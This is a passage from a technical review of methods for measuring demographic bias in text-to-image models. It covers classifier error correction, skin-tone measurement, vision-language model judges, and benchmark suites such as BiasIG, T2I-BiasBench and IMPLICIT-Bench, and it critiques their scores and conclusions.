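*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) turned this formula into a procedure called Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM). It takes the classifier's error rates from a test on labelled photographs. The classifier then labels many batches of generated images, typically 30 batches of 400. CLEAM averages the reported shares, then applies the correction formula to the average and to both ends of its 95% confidence interval. This gives an estimate of the true share and an interval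 around it.

To test the method, the team paid crowdworkers to label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, an older face generator that takes no prompt. Women made up 64.2% of the faces. A classifier that correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men gave an estimate of 61.0%, which CLEAM corrected to 63.8%. A weaker classifier, which correctly labelled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, gave an estimate close to parity, 53.2%, which CLEAM corrected to 63.6%.

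The team also tested Stable Diffusion, with CLIP as the classifier. For the prompt "a photo with the face of an individual", the true share of women was 18.6%, and the estimate was 20.3% with CLIP and 18.7% with CLEAM. The paper gives CLIP's error as 9.14% of the true share, which is only 1.7 percentage points.

Teo and colleagues argue that such errors cast doubt on earlier research into making image generators fairer. For example, the reported improvement from one method was 2.35%, which is less than the 4.98% error they found with the same classifier. This is a reason for caution, but the improvement may still be real. If the classifier made the same errors before and after the change, the measured difference would be slightly smaller than the true one but in the same direction.

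CLEAM has a more serious limitation when an audit covers many prompts, because it uses one pair of error rates for all the images. A detector might misclassify men more often in pictures of nurses than in pictures of firefighters. A single correction would then leave some of the error in place, and the remaining error would look like an occupational stereotype. Hand-labelling a sample of images for each prompt would solve this, but it would require much of the labour that the classifier was supposed to save.

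An alternative is to account for the classifier's labelling errors when testing whether a difference is statistically significant. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, developed such tests for auditing collections of face images. The tests compare the mix of sexes, age groups or skin types in a collection with a reference distribution.

### Racial categories

With more than two groups, the correction needs a table of how often members of each group receive each label. The correction works badly if the classifier often confuses two of the groups. Suppose a classifier labels 60% of Latino faces and 40% of Indian faces as Latino. In a set with only these two groups, the correction would divide by the difference, 0.20, so a five-point margin of error would become 25 points.

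*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used the FairFace classifier to label 56,000 faces from eight models, four Western and four Chinese. On photographs of real people, FairFace identified sex correctly in 97% of cases, race in 90% and age group in 73%. It was much less accurate on Latino and Indian faces than on white, Black and Asian ones, so the study combined Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". Human raters also confused these three groups with one another. Merging them makes the labels more reliable, but the audit can no longer detect a model that draws many Latino people and no Indians.

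The study examined whether emotion words in a prompt change who appears. It used "a photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing" and six versions that added an emotion, such as "happy" or "sad", with 1,000 images per prompt from each model. Negative emotions generally shifted the images towards white, middle-aged men. Because an angry or fearful expression might confuse the classifier, FairFace, the team generated test faces with the sex, race and age named in the prompt and checked FairFace's labels against those words. FairFace correctly identified the sex of at least 97% of men and women for every emotion, and it rarely confused Asian and white faces. Errors caused by facial expressions are therefore unlikely to explain much of the shift towards men.

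The result for attractiveness is harder to interpret. Software rated 46% of the disgusted faces as unattractive, compared with 3.4% of the neutral ones, but a grimace can make anyone less attractive. Replacing images without a detectable face may also have introduced error. The team did this most often for fear, because several models drew people covering their faces with their hands. If the models drew women this way more often than men, replacing those images would have overstated the share of men among fearful faces.

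The measured shares of small groups are especially sensitive to label error. Young Black women made up only 1.3% of the faces on average, about a quarter of the study's benchmark for an unbiased generator. If FairFace had wrongly put just 1% of all other faces into this group, those errors would account for about three-quarters of the 1.3%, and the true share could be much lower. Mislabelling young Black women as members of other groups would have the opposite effect.

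*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose VLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to assign race to the people in generated images. The method borrows from US anti-discrimination law, which accepts evidence based on neutral details that correlate with race, such as a job applicant's name or a borrower's neighbourhood. Each prompt named one of 50 occupations, 50 places or 50 surnames. The team generated 100 images per prompt with three models and compared the racial mix for each prompt with US census data.

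The average total variation distance from the census figures was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. All three models under-represented Black people. Imagen 4 Fast fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%. For surnames strongly linked to one national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, the distance was below 0.1 in every model. For Charles, a surname with a relatively large share of Black bearers, the images showed too few Black faces.

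Two members of the team labelled 300 of the images to check Gemini's labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.715 between Gemini and the two people, not far below the agreement between the two people. But for the Hispanic category, a version of kappa for three raters was only 0.463. In 59% of the disagreements over that category, the alternative label was white, and in 33% it was Asian. Gemini tended to label faces as Hispanic that the human raters considered white.

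Correcting this error by moving the disputed faces from Hispanic to white would strengthen the findings that Imagen 4 Fast generates too many white people for occupations and that Stable Diffusion generates too few Hispanic people. But it would weaken, and might reverse, the finding that Imagen 4 Fast generates too many Hispanic people for place names. The error also affects the total variation distances, so the small differences between Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast mean little.

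### Measuring skin tone from pixels

Skin tone may seem easier to measure than race because colour is a physical property of the image. Software first separates the skin from hair, eyes and background. It then converts the colour of the skin pixels to CIELAB, a system that describes colours by lightness (*L*\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white), a red–green value (*a*\*) and a yellow–blue value (*b*\*). Many researchers combine two of these into the individual typology angle, or ITA:

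ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin. For example, skin with a lightness of 70 and a yellow–blue value (*b*\*) of 15 has an angle of 53°. If dimmer lighting reduces the lightness to 60 and *b*\* stays the same, the angle falls to 34°, although the face has not changed. If a model draws miners underground and newsreaders in a studio, the miners will therefore appear to have darker skin. Lighting adds only random noise if it varies in the same way for every prompt.

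The measured skin colour also depends on which pixels are used. Mucher and colleagues averaged the colour of all visible skin, while other researchers group the skin pixels by colour and keep only the brightest group. The second method avoids shadows but gives lighter results for the same face. Mucher and colleagues also asked for a standard ID photo with a clean background in every prompt, which makes images easier to compare but does not remove every shadow.

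To report skin types instead of angles, researchers need a scale such as Fitzpatrick, which classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun. A generated face has no such reaction, so any Fitzpatrick type assigned to it is a guess from appearance. The scale also distinguishes light tones more finely than dark ones. Lafargue and colleagues still prefer it because dermatologists have defined the types carefully. But their three non-expert annotators could hardly tell types III and IV apart, so the team merged them. The team also found that the same ITA value can occur in several Fitzpatrick types, so no set of cut-offs can convert ITA values into Fitzpatrick types without errors.

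The ten-step Monk scale covers dark skin better and describes only appearance, but its neighbouring steps look very similar. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) tested three VLMs on 1,515 photographs of 19 people with known positions on the scale. Each VLM received the photograph next to a picture of the ten tones and chose a number. The best, GPT-5 mini, chose the exact step in only 35% of cases, but its average error was just under one step. On a reduced scale of light, medium and dark, GPT-5 mini was right 81% of the time (kappa 0.714). Volunteers recruited at a university were less accurate on average.

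Maurya and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini label 2,515 generated portraits of people in 210 occupations, whom the prompts described as coming from a high-income or low-income family. The low-income portraits were darker by an average of 1.61 steps for GPT-5 Image Mini, 1.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.79 for Grok 2 Image. Random errors of about one step per image mostly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of images, so they can't explain these gaps.

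A systematic error could explain the gaps if GPT-5 mini rated the same skin as darker in shabbier clothes or dimmer light. Half of the prompts specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up, which should reduce such differences. The gaps were somewhat smaller for these prompts, at 1.52, 1.43 and 0.64 steps, so the setting probably accounts for only a small part of the effect. The labeller's accuracy on generated faces is uncertain because the test used only photographs of real people.

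Skin measurements can reveal differences that racial labels hide, as in Balestri's audit. In the study by Mucher and colleagues, the faces that Gemini labelled as Black had an average skin lightness of 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. The Imagen figure comes from only 172 of about 15,000 images.

### Vision-language models as judges

Researchers use VLM judges for stereotypes that no face classifier covers, such as whether someone looks rich, religious or competent. They usually show the judge an image and a question with a few possible answers, including "neither" or "cannot be determined".

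Dai and colleagues gave the same 16,470 images from IMPLICIT-Bench, their benchmark of stereotyped scenes, to Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4. Each model classified every image as showing the stereotypical attribute, the opposite attribute or neither.

| Qwen3-VL's answer | GPT-5.4: stereotype | GPT-5.4: opposite | GPT-5.4: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 5,213 | 77 | 2,463 |
| Opposite | 54 | 2,228 | 807 |
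| Neither | 214 | 178 | 5,236 |

The two judges, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, agreed on 77% of the images (kappa of about 0.64) and gave opposite answers for only 0.8%. In 86% of the disagreements, Qwen3-VL named one of the two attributes and GPT-5.4 answered "neither". The judges seem to differ mainly in their threshold for naming an attribute. Random variation is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreements, since two separate installations of Qwen3-VL agreed on 96% of a sample of 450 images.

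The stricter judge flags fewer stereotypes, but the two judges' rankings differ less than their counts. Both put the benchmark's 11 types of bias in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be an identical order). The correlation for individual scenes was 0.74. An audit with one VLM judge is therefore better evidence of which stereotypes are strongest than of how common they are.

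Scores on a scale cause further problems. Dai and colleagues had three judges rate how stereotypical an image was, from 0 to 5. On average, Qwen3-VL rated images meant to show the stereotype 3.21 points higher than images meant to show its opposite. For InternVL3, a smaller model from another developer, the difference was only 1.05 points, and it gave both images the same score in 39% of cases. Its ratings also matched human ratings less closely.

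The choice of judge changed one of the study's conclusions. The study tested several ways to make images less stereotypical and scored the results on both bias and faithfulness to the prompt. On a subset of the benchmark, three of four methods improved this combined score when Qwen3-VL was the judge, but none clearly did when InternVL3 was. All four methods reduced stereotyping by both judges' scores. InternVL3 may be too insensitive to detect the overall improvement. But Qwen3-VL is not fully independent, because it rewrote the prompts for one of the methods and belongs to the same family as the image generator.

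Some errors come from the way model judges use context. One image showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. People rated the stereotype at 0.42 out of 5, while Qwen3-VL and another judge both rated it 4. Dai and colleagues think the judges treated the trophies as a masculine cue and gave too little weight to the woman. Another image showed a person driving a golf cart to help someone at a resort. People rated the racial stereotype at 4.25 on average, but Qwen3-VL rated it 0.

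Accuracy figures for VLM judges can be misleading if one answer is much more common than the others. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label photographs, storyboards and comics as biased, counter-biased or neutral. Each was about two people, one of whom fits a stereotype. Gemini's labels matched the human labels for 69.5% of the images from proprietary models and 92.7% of those from open models.

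Human labellers marked 93.6% of the open models' images as neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have done slightly better than the judge on them. On the proprietary models' images, the same program would have been right only about 40% of the time, so the judge's 69.5% there is more impressive than its much higher score on the open models.

Despite that average, the judge did poorly on some kinds of image. For photographs that GPT-Image-2 generated from English prompts, it was right 53% of the time, while always answering "neutral" would have been right 68% of the time. Its instructions may partly explain this, since they allowed "cannot be determined" only when an image contained no visual clue. Park and colleagues considered the judge too inaccurate on images from the proprietary models and based their main results on human labels.

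## Benchmark suites and their combined scores

Most of the audits described so far used their own prompts, categories and formulas, which makes their results hard to compare. A benchmark suite is a published, standard set of all three, so anyone can run the same test on a new model. Most suites cover several attributes and report a few summary scores.

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applies the same three measures to more than 100 publicly available models. This makes it possible to compare older models with newer ones, and photorealistic models with those made for animation or art. The drawback of a fixed procedure is that a poor choice of labels or baseline affects every score the suite produces.

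### How BiasIG works

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a suite of 47,040 prompts devoted to social bias. It succeeds two versions from 2024, FAIntbench and *BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

Each prompt starts from one of 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite characteristics (such as rich and poor) or 11 social relations (such as husband and wife). A neutral prompt, such as "a nurse", adds no sex, age or race. An explicit prompt adds one of two sexes, three age groups or four races, so there are about nine explicit prompts for every neutral one. GPT-4o then added details of the surroundings and of the person's expression, manner or clothing, and the team checked these by hand. Each occupation therefore appears in many wordings, which matters because Balestri found that near-synonyms can produce images of very different people. But a detail about clothing may hint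 at a person's sex even in a neutral prompt.

The team generated eight images per prompt, and a VLM judge fine-tuned on 195,028 photographs of faces labelled them. On 1,000 generated images, the judge's labels matched those of a human panel for sex in every case, for race in 98.6% and for age in 95.2%. The four race labels are White, Black, East Asian and South Asian, so the judge must assign a figure who looks Latino to one of these groups or discard the image.

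BiasIG compares the labels with world population figures, or with US labour statistics for sex and age within occupations. With *p*ᵢ as group *i*'s share of the images and *q*ᵢ as its share in the baseline, the score for neutral prompts is:

Score = ½ × (1 + Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / (√Σ*p*ᵢ² × √Σ*q*ᵢ²))

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two distributions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no group. A higher score means less bias. Because shares can't be negative, the score can't fall below 0.5, and it usually can't get close to 0.5. Against a 50–50 baseline, a model that draws only men gets the worst possible score, 0.85. BiasIG multiplies its scores by 100, so this model would get 85, which can look like a good score.

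The score also depends heavily on the baseline. For an occupation that is 90% female, a model that draws only women would score 99.7, while one that draws equal numbers of women and men would score 89.

For explicit prompts, the score is simply the success rate, the share of images that show the requested attribute.

### Ignorance and discrimination

Luo and colleagues distinguish two patterns of bias. A model shows "ignorance" when it over-represents the same group whatever the prompt says, and "discrimination" when it links one group with favourable descriptions and another with unfavourable ones. They argue that ignorance is a sign of too little training data about some groups, and that discrimination is a sign of stereotyped associations in the data.

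The manifestation factor distinguishes ignorance from discrimination using paired prompts such as "rich" and "poor". It starts at 0.5. If a group's share is above the baseline for both prompts, or below it for both, the factor falls towards ignorance. If the share is above the baseline for one prompt and below it for the other, the factor rises towards discrimination. Each step equals the sum of the two squared deviations, multiplied by a weight.

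The result depends on the baseline. Suppose white people make up 70% of the people a model draws for "rich" and 50% for "poor". Against a baseline of 20%, both shares are too high, and the factor falls by 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34 before weighting. Against a baseline of 60%, one is too high and the other too low, so the factor rises by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The same images therefore count as ignorance in the first case and discrimination in the second. Comparing the two prompts directly would show the 20-point gap between rich and poor without a baseline.

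### What BiasIG found

BiasIG tested eight models from 2024 or earlier. The table also includes three methods for reducing bias, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The explicit scores come from BIGbench, which tested the same models.

| Model or method | Neutral prompts | Explicit prompts | Manifestation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 89.3 | 92.5 | 0.625 |
| SDXL Turbo | 87.8 | 89.0 | 0.626 |
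| LCM-SDXL | 86.9 | 88.9 | 0.628 |
| SDXL Lightning | 85.8 | 87.3 | 0.657 |
| Stable Cascade | 88.9 | 87.3 | 0.652 |
| Playground 2.5 | 84.8 | 92.3 | 0.654 |
| PixArt-Σ | 82.4 | 95.7 | 0.649 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 0.640 |
| with FairDiffusion | 89.2 | – | 0.583 |
| with PreciseDebias | 93.4 | – | 0.576 |
| with Finetune Fair Diffusion | 92.3 | – | 0.559 |

Of the eight models, PixArt-Σ has the most skewed defaults but follows explicit requests best. Averaging the two scores would rank it second and hide both facts.

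The models did better on sex than on race. For "an attractive person", 79% to 100% of the people drawn by each of the five models with published figures were white, and at least 99% looked young. The three faster versions of SDXL (Turbo, LCM and Lightning) all scored below the original on both kinds of prompt. Small gaps should be treated with caution, because SDXL Turbo scored 87.8 in the main test but 87.2 in both repeat runs that Luo and colleagues report for BIGbench with the same number of images per prompt.

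Naming one demographic attribute in a prompt can also change another in the images. When prompted for a "tennis player", SDXL Turbo produced 51% women, but only 35% when the prompt specified an East Asian player and 22% when it specified a South Asian one. This is a problem for FairDiffusion and PreciseDebias, which add demographic terms to prompts. Adding "South Asian" to improve the racial mix may produce more men.

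PreciseDebias, which uses a language model to add these terms, had the best score for neutral prompts. Luo and colleagues describe its gain over plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 as 7.8%, but that percentage means little on a scale that doesn't start at zero. PreciseDebias closed about half of the gap between plain Stable Diffusion 1.5's score and a perfect 100.

All the manifestation factors are above 0.5, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that scarce data alone does not explain the bias. They add that PixArt-Σ had a much smaller training set but a similar factor. This is weak evidence about causes, since the models differ in many other ways and the suite examines only their output. The three debiasing methods have lower factors, but this does not necessarily mean that they target discrimination in particular, because shrinking every deviation from the baseline by about a quarter would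 lower the factor as much as PreciseDebias did.

### Letting a language model choose what to test

BiasIG can find only the biases its designers thought to include. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-3 to list biases that might be relevant to each prompt and write altered prompts for each bias. For gender, these might specify a man and a woman. The researchers generated 48 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and a vision-language model answered questions about the images.

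TIBET then measures how much the answers for the original images overlap with those for each altered set. The bias score is 0 if the original images resemble all the altered sets equally and 1 if they resemble only one. For example, if the images for "a computer programmer" overlap by 0.8 with the male set and 0.4 with the female set, each value is 0.2 from the mean of 0.6. The largest possible deviation with two sets is 0.5, so the score is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

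This design can find details that a fixed list would miss, such as glasses on nearly every programmer. Chinchure and colleagues also argue that averaging one attribute over many prompts can hide a bias that matters for only some of them. But the score can fail when altering the prompt doesn't change the images. In IMPLICIT-Bench, Qwen-Image drew men even for "a woman mover". The male and female sets would then look alike, and TIBET would give a bias score near 0 despite the extremely strong default.

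Luo and colleagues object that the language model's own biases can influence what TIBET tests. The scores are also harder to compare across prompts, because each prompt may have a different list of biases. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) extends the approach with BiasConnect, a tool for studying how biases interact, as sex and ethnicity did for the tennis players.

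OpenBias, a 2024 system by D'Incà and colleagues, also uses a language model to propose biases. *MineTheGap* (2025), which presents a rival method, ran it on 200 prompts that its own search had selected as biased. OpenBias proposed 19 different biases. For a prompt about a hedgehog in a rattan basket, it proposed the type of animal and the basket's material, then discarded both because the prompt already specified them. Discarding them was reasonable, but OpenBias did not detect the bias that MineTheGap had flagged in the images.

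*AutoDebias* (2025) reports a detection accuracy of 31.1% for OpenBias and 91.6% for its own method. The comparison favours AutoDebias, because the test included details such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias was not designed to detect, and annotators had removed ambiguous images. The 31.1% is therefore a poor guide to how well OpenBias would detect a skew in sex or age.

### Bias as one part of a broader test

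Some suites treat social bias as one of many properties. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), known as HEIM, tested the 26 recent models that were accessible in July 2023, using 62 scenarios and both human ratings and automatic measures. *A Framework for Critical Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) lists HEIM's 12 aspects, which include bias, fairness, toxicity, image quality, originality and efficiency. HEIM's results are now mainly of historical interest, but it established the idea of testing many models on many properties under the same conditions.

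*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers toxicity, privacy and fairness with about 70,000 prompts, some of which the team used to generate training images. Three of its 12 tasks cover sex, age and race. BiasIG's comparison of benchmarks lists only 236 prompts for T2ISafety, which suggests that the part used to test for bias is small. Li and colleagues trained their own judge, ImageGuard, on 68,000 images labelled by people. They tested 12 models and found persistent problems with racial fairness.

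T2ISafety's fairness score equals 1 minus the normalised entropy, so 0 means parity. Its scale is very different from BiasIG's, as a comparison with a 50–50 baseline shows:

| Men and women in the images | Total variation distance | T2ISafety score (0 is best) | BiasIG score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 80–20 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 100–0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

When the share of men in the generated images increases from 80% to 100%, the T2ISafety score rises by 0.72, but the BiasIG score falls by only about 0.08. The suites also use different racial categories, and only T2ISafety has a Latino group. Scores can therefore be compared within a suite but not between suites.

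### A composite that misses the direction

Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, combined 13 measures in one framework. They tested three small open models with about 100 images per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 15. Software captioned the images and searched the captions for words that indicate sex, ethnicity and other attributes. The main summary for prompts about people is:

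Composite = (parity difference + (1 − normalised entropy) + stereotype score) / 3

The parity difference is the absolute difference between two groups' shares. The stereotype score is the share of stereotyped terms among the stereotyped and diverse terms in the captions. With two groups, the first two parts of the composite score both measure imbalance, so the composite counts it twice. Neither part shows which group is larger.

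The prompt "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital" shows the problem. The last column is the share of men minus the share of women, so 0 means parity.

| Model | Men | Women | Sex unclear | Composite | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala Lightning | 91% | 6% | 3% | 0.76 | +0.85 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 24% | 34% | 42% | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

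Gemini's composite score is worse than Koala's, which is the right ranking if the goal is parity. But a reader who saw only the scores would probably conclude that both models draw doctors as men. Jaiswal and colleagues recognise this flaw and recommend a signed measure.

The stereotype score might have shown the direction of the bias, but the published composite scores for doctors seem to leave it out. Koala's composite is 0.76, which is exactly the average of its parity difference (0.85) and its entropy part (0.67). The other two models' composites also match the average of these two parts.

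The paper's "bias amplification" measure has a related problem. It adds up each group's distance from an equal share, so it does not measure whether a model exaggerates imbalances in its training data. The paper reports 0.00 for Gemini's doctors and concludes that the model is not reinforcing a stereotype. The paper's formula actually gives 1.33, the maximum for three categories (men, women and unclear).

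Even with a signed measure, opposite skews would cancel in an average across prompts, as with Karlo's images of engineers and library assistants. An audit therefore needs to report the signed result for each prompt and the average of the absolute values across prompts. With more than two groups, it needs a separate difference for each group.

A sign also wouldn't help with the score of 0.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best in the study. Surgical masks and gowns hid the sex of 42% of the doctors it generated, so the true share of men could be anywhere from 24% to 66%. Jaiswal and colleagues propose adding such clothing to prompts to reduce bias. This hides the attribute from the labelling software, but it doesn't show that the model draws a fairer mix of people.

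The overall ranking also depends on these doctor scores. When scores are averaged over all five prompts, including one about an animal and one about an insect, Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranks first with 0.37 and Gemini third with 0.47. Without the doctor prompt, Gemini ranks first with 0.33 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 third with 0.45.

### Do quality scorers favour some groups?

Bias can also enter a suite through its measures of image quality. Researchers often measure quality with reward models, which are trained to predict which images people prefer or how well an image fits its prompt. Developers also use them to filter training data, choose the best of several images and tune image models. If a reward model gives higher scores to white faces, an image model can improve its quality score by drawing more white people.

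Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested for this in two ways. They first used the scorers to improve images. Over 100 steps, software made small changes to the noise that produces a picture to raise its score, while the prompt and the image generator stayed the same. With PickScore as the scorer, the share of images that a filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

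To study race, the team searched for noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from a neutral prompt about a doctor. They then raised the score and labelled the person again. Among people first labelled as non-white, 89.2% were relabelled as white with the scorer HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. When the team lowered the score instead, non-white people mostly stayed non-white. This suggests that the scorers influence the direction of change, although part of the shift may occur because any change to such carefully chosen noise returns the image to the generator's usual white default.

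In the second test, the scorers rated sets of matched images that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or sex. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". The scorers also tended to rate men higher for male-dominated jobs and women higher for female-dominated jobs. The matching was imperfect because the images sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background.

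In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) changed only one property of an image at a time. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in small steps in 210 photographs of real faces and 54 generated faces, and four scorers rated every version with the prompt "a photo". Scores should rise as the skin gets lighter if a scorer is biased towards light skin, but should be highest for the original and fall in both directions if it penalises editing.

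On the real photographs, PickScore and LAION-Aesthetics showed the second pattern. Xu then made the same change to everything except the skin, and the penalty was about as large. Both scorers therefore seem to penalize the editing itself, a tendency Xu calls a preference for fidelity. The pattern did not hold up for ImageReward or HPS.

Generated faces gave a misleading result in Xu's test of LAION-Aesthetics. When used to choose the best of four versions, LAION-Aesthetics favoured darker skin by 26.1° on the ITA scale for generated faces, but showed no clear preference for real ones (0.2° towards lighter skin). Xu attributes the difference to how the image generator renders different skin tones.

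The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Xu describes the work as "complementary, not corrective", because lightening someone's skin does not change their apparent race, which also depends on hair and facial features. The fidelity explanation also does not account for the results from HPS and ImageReward, the two scorers with the clearest preference for white people in the other study. But Xu's result for generated faces raises doubt about the matched images, which were also synthetic. If the software that made them rendered white faces with better lighting or fewer flaws, a scorer could rank those faces higher without any preference for white people.

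Standardised photographs of real people could help settle the question. Abdel Magid and colleagues used such a collection, the Chicago Face Database, to label race. If HPS and ImageReward still ranked white people highest across many portraits with the same lighting and background, differences in rendering could not be the cause. If the gap disappeared, the matched images would be the likelier source. Researchers would need to score the portraits with occupation prompts as well as neutral ones, because a scorer might give everyone equal scores for "a photo" and still give men higher scores for "a photo of an engineer".

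## Testing whether a requested feature appears

With a neutral prompt, researchers have to decide what the right mix of people would be. An explicit prompt largely removes that problem because it supplies the target. Researchers usually measure the success rate.

Early evidence of failures came from examples. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports that Stable Diffusion kept drawing poor people with stereotypically Black faces, even when the prompt specified a white person, and concludes that the model could not separate poverty from Blackness regardless of the prompt. That is a strong claim to base on examples, which don't show how often the model fails.

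*INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, all now outdated, with prompts that included "a female lawyer", "a black CEO" and "an Asian firefighter". The researchers generated 100 images per prompt and used software to label the sex and skin tone of the people in them. On average, 2.9% of the sex labels and 66.8% of the skin tone labels did not match the prompt. Jin and colleagues accept error rates below 20%, so all nine models passed for sex and none passed for skin tone.

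These two averages are hard to compare because there were two labels for sex but five for skin tone, each covering two steps of the Monk scale. Random labels would be wrong half the time for sex and 80% of the time for skin tone. A word such as "Asian" also doesn't correspond to a single skin tone, so many of the errors may be near misses. Jin and colleagues make the same point about one model, SDXL Lightning. They blame the high error on poor descriptions of skin tone in the training captions, but they did not test this.

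Newer models still seem to have trouble with some requests. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, found that explicit prompts worked well for sex and age but less reliably for race. When they requested Hispanic or Latino people, 46.9% of the images from Flux were labelled "Asian", compared with 22.4% for Qwen-Image and 12.7% for HiDream. Labelling software often confuses these groups, but its errors could not explain such different results if the error rate were the same for all three models.

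An average error rate can also hide a difference between requests. If a model fails 1% of requests for male lawyers and 5% of requests for female lawyers, its average error rate is 3%. To find the difference, evaluators need two prompts that are identical except for the attribute, and a neutral prompt that shows what the model depicts when the attribute is unspecified.

### How IMPLICIT-Bench builds matched prompts

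Dai and colleagues built IMPLICIT-Bench around such comparisons. They started from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of English sentence pairs originally used to test language models. Each pair has one sentence that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. In one pair, a fast and athletic person is called Jerome in the first sentence and Tom in the second.

A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, identified the contrast behind each pair, in this case between a Black person and a White person. It then wrote three prompts for one scene. The neutral prompt was "A person sprinting on a track field", and the other two replaced "a person" with "a Black person" or "a White person".

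Qwen-Image generated images from each of the three prompts with the same three seeds, producing nine images per scene. Differences between images with the same seed therefore come from the wording. Using three seeds also gives a rough idea of whether the neutral prompt has a consistent default.

A VLM judge then received each image without its prompt, so it had no information about which attribute, if any, the prompt had requested. The judge had to choose whether the image showed a Black person, a White person or neither, with the first two options in random order.

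Some prompts fit their category less clearly than this example. One scene in the gender category is "Gentlemen going around together", and its explicit prompts describe the gentlemen as wealthy or homeless. Dai and colleagues kept the categories from the original collections, so a result for "gender" is not always about the sex of the people in the images.

Neutral prompts may also contain hints. A language model classified only 37% of 300 candidate scenes as free of hints towards either attribute, compared with 98% of plain prompts such as "a photo of a mover". Where a scene hinted at the stereotype, its images leaned further towards the stereotype than images for the plain prompt. The benchmark therefore counts some responses to hints in the scene as defaults.

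### Requests for and against the default

Across the 1,831 scenes in the final benchmark, 52% of Qwen-Image's neutral images showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. The table groups the scenes by how many of their three neutral images showed the stereotype. It also includes results for an older model, Stable Diffusion 3, with the scenes grouped by that model's own neutral images.

| Model and neutral images showing the stereotype | Stereotype requests that succeed | Opposite requests that succeed | Opposite requests that produce the stereotype |
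|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, none | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image, one or two | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image, all three | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, none | 26.7% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, one or two | 76.5% | 37.2% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, all three | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

Where the default was strongest, the gap between requests for the stereotype and requests for the opposite attribute was 44 points for Qwen-Image and 59 points for Stable Diffusion 3. Qwen-Image's 97% on requests for the stereotype is little evidence of how well it follows prompts. All the neutral images in these scenes already showed the stereotype, so a model that ignored the extra word would have scored 100%. The result for the opposite attribute is more informative, because naming it raised its share from zero in the neutral images to 54%.

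Among images that showed one of the two attributes, opposite requests succeeded less often when the default was stronger. Qwen-Image produced the requested attribute in 93% of these images with no default, 81% with a weaker one and 63% with the strongest. For Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 87%, 62% and 44%, so with the strongest defaults it produced the stereotype more often than the requested attribute. The table's overall success rate for opposite requests, however, is higher with a strong default than with none, because many scenes without a default produce images in which the judge detects neither attribute.

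The choice of judge affects the size of the gap. Qwen3-VL both sorted the scenes into groups and labelled the results of the explicit prompts, so consistent errors in its labels could widen the gap. When GPT-5.4 labelled those results instead, Qwen-Image's gap in the group with the strongest default fell from 44 to 33 points. Dai and colleagues also repeated the test on new images, generated from 300 scenes with new seeds, and the gap in that group was 46 points (95% interval 37 to 54).

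These comparisons do not prove that a strong default causes requests to fail. Scenes with strong defaults may differ in other ways. For example, their opposite attributes may be harder to draw. Dai and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation for this reason.

### How the choice of scenes affects the results

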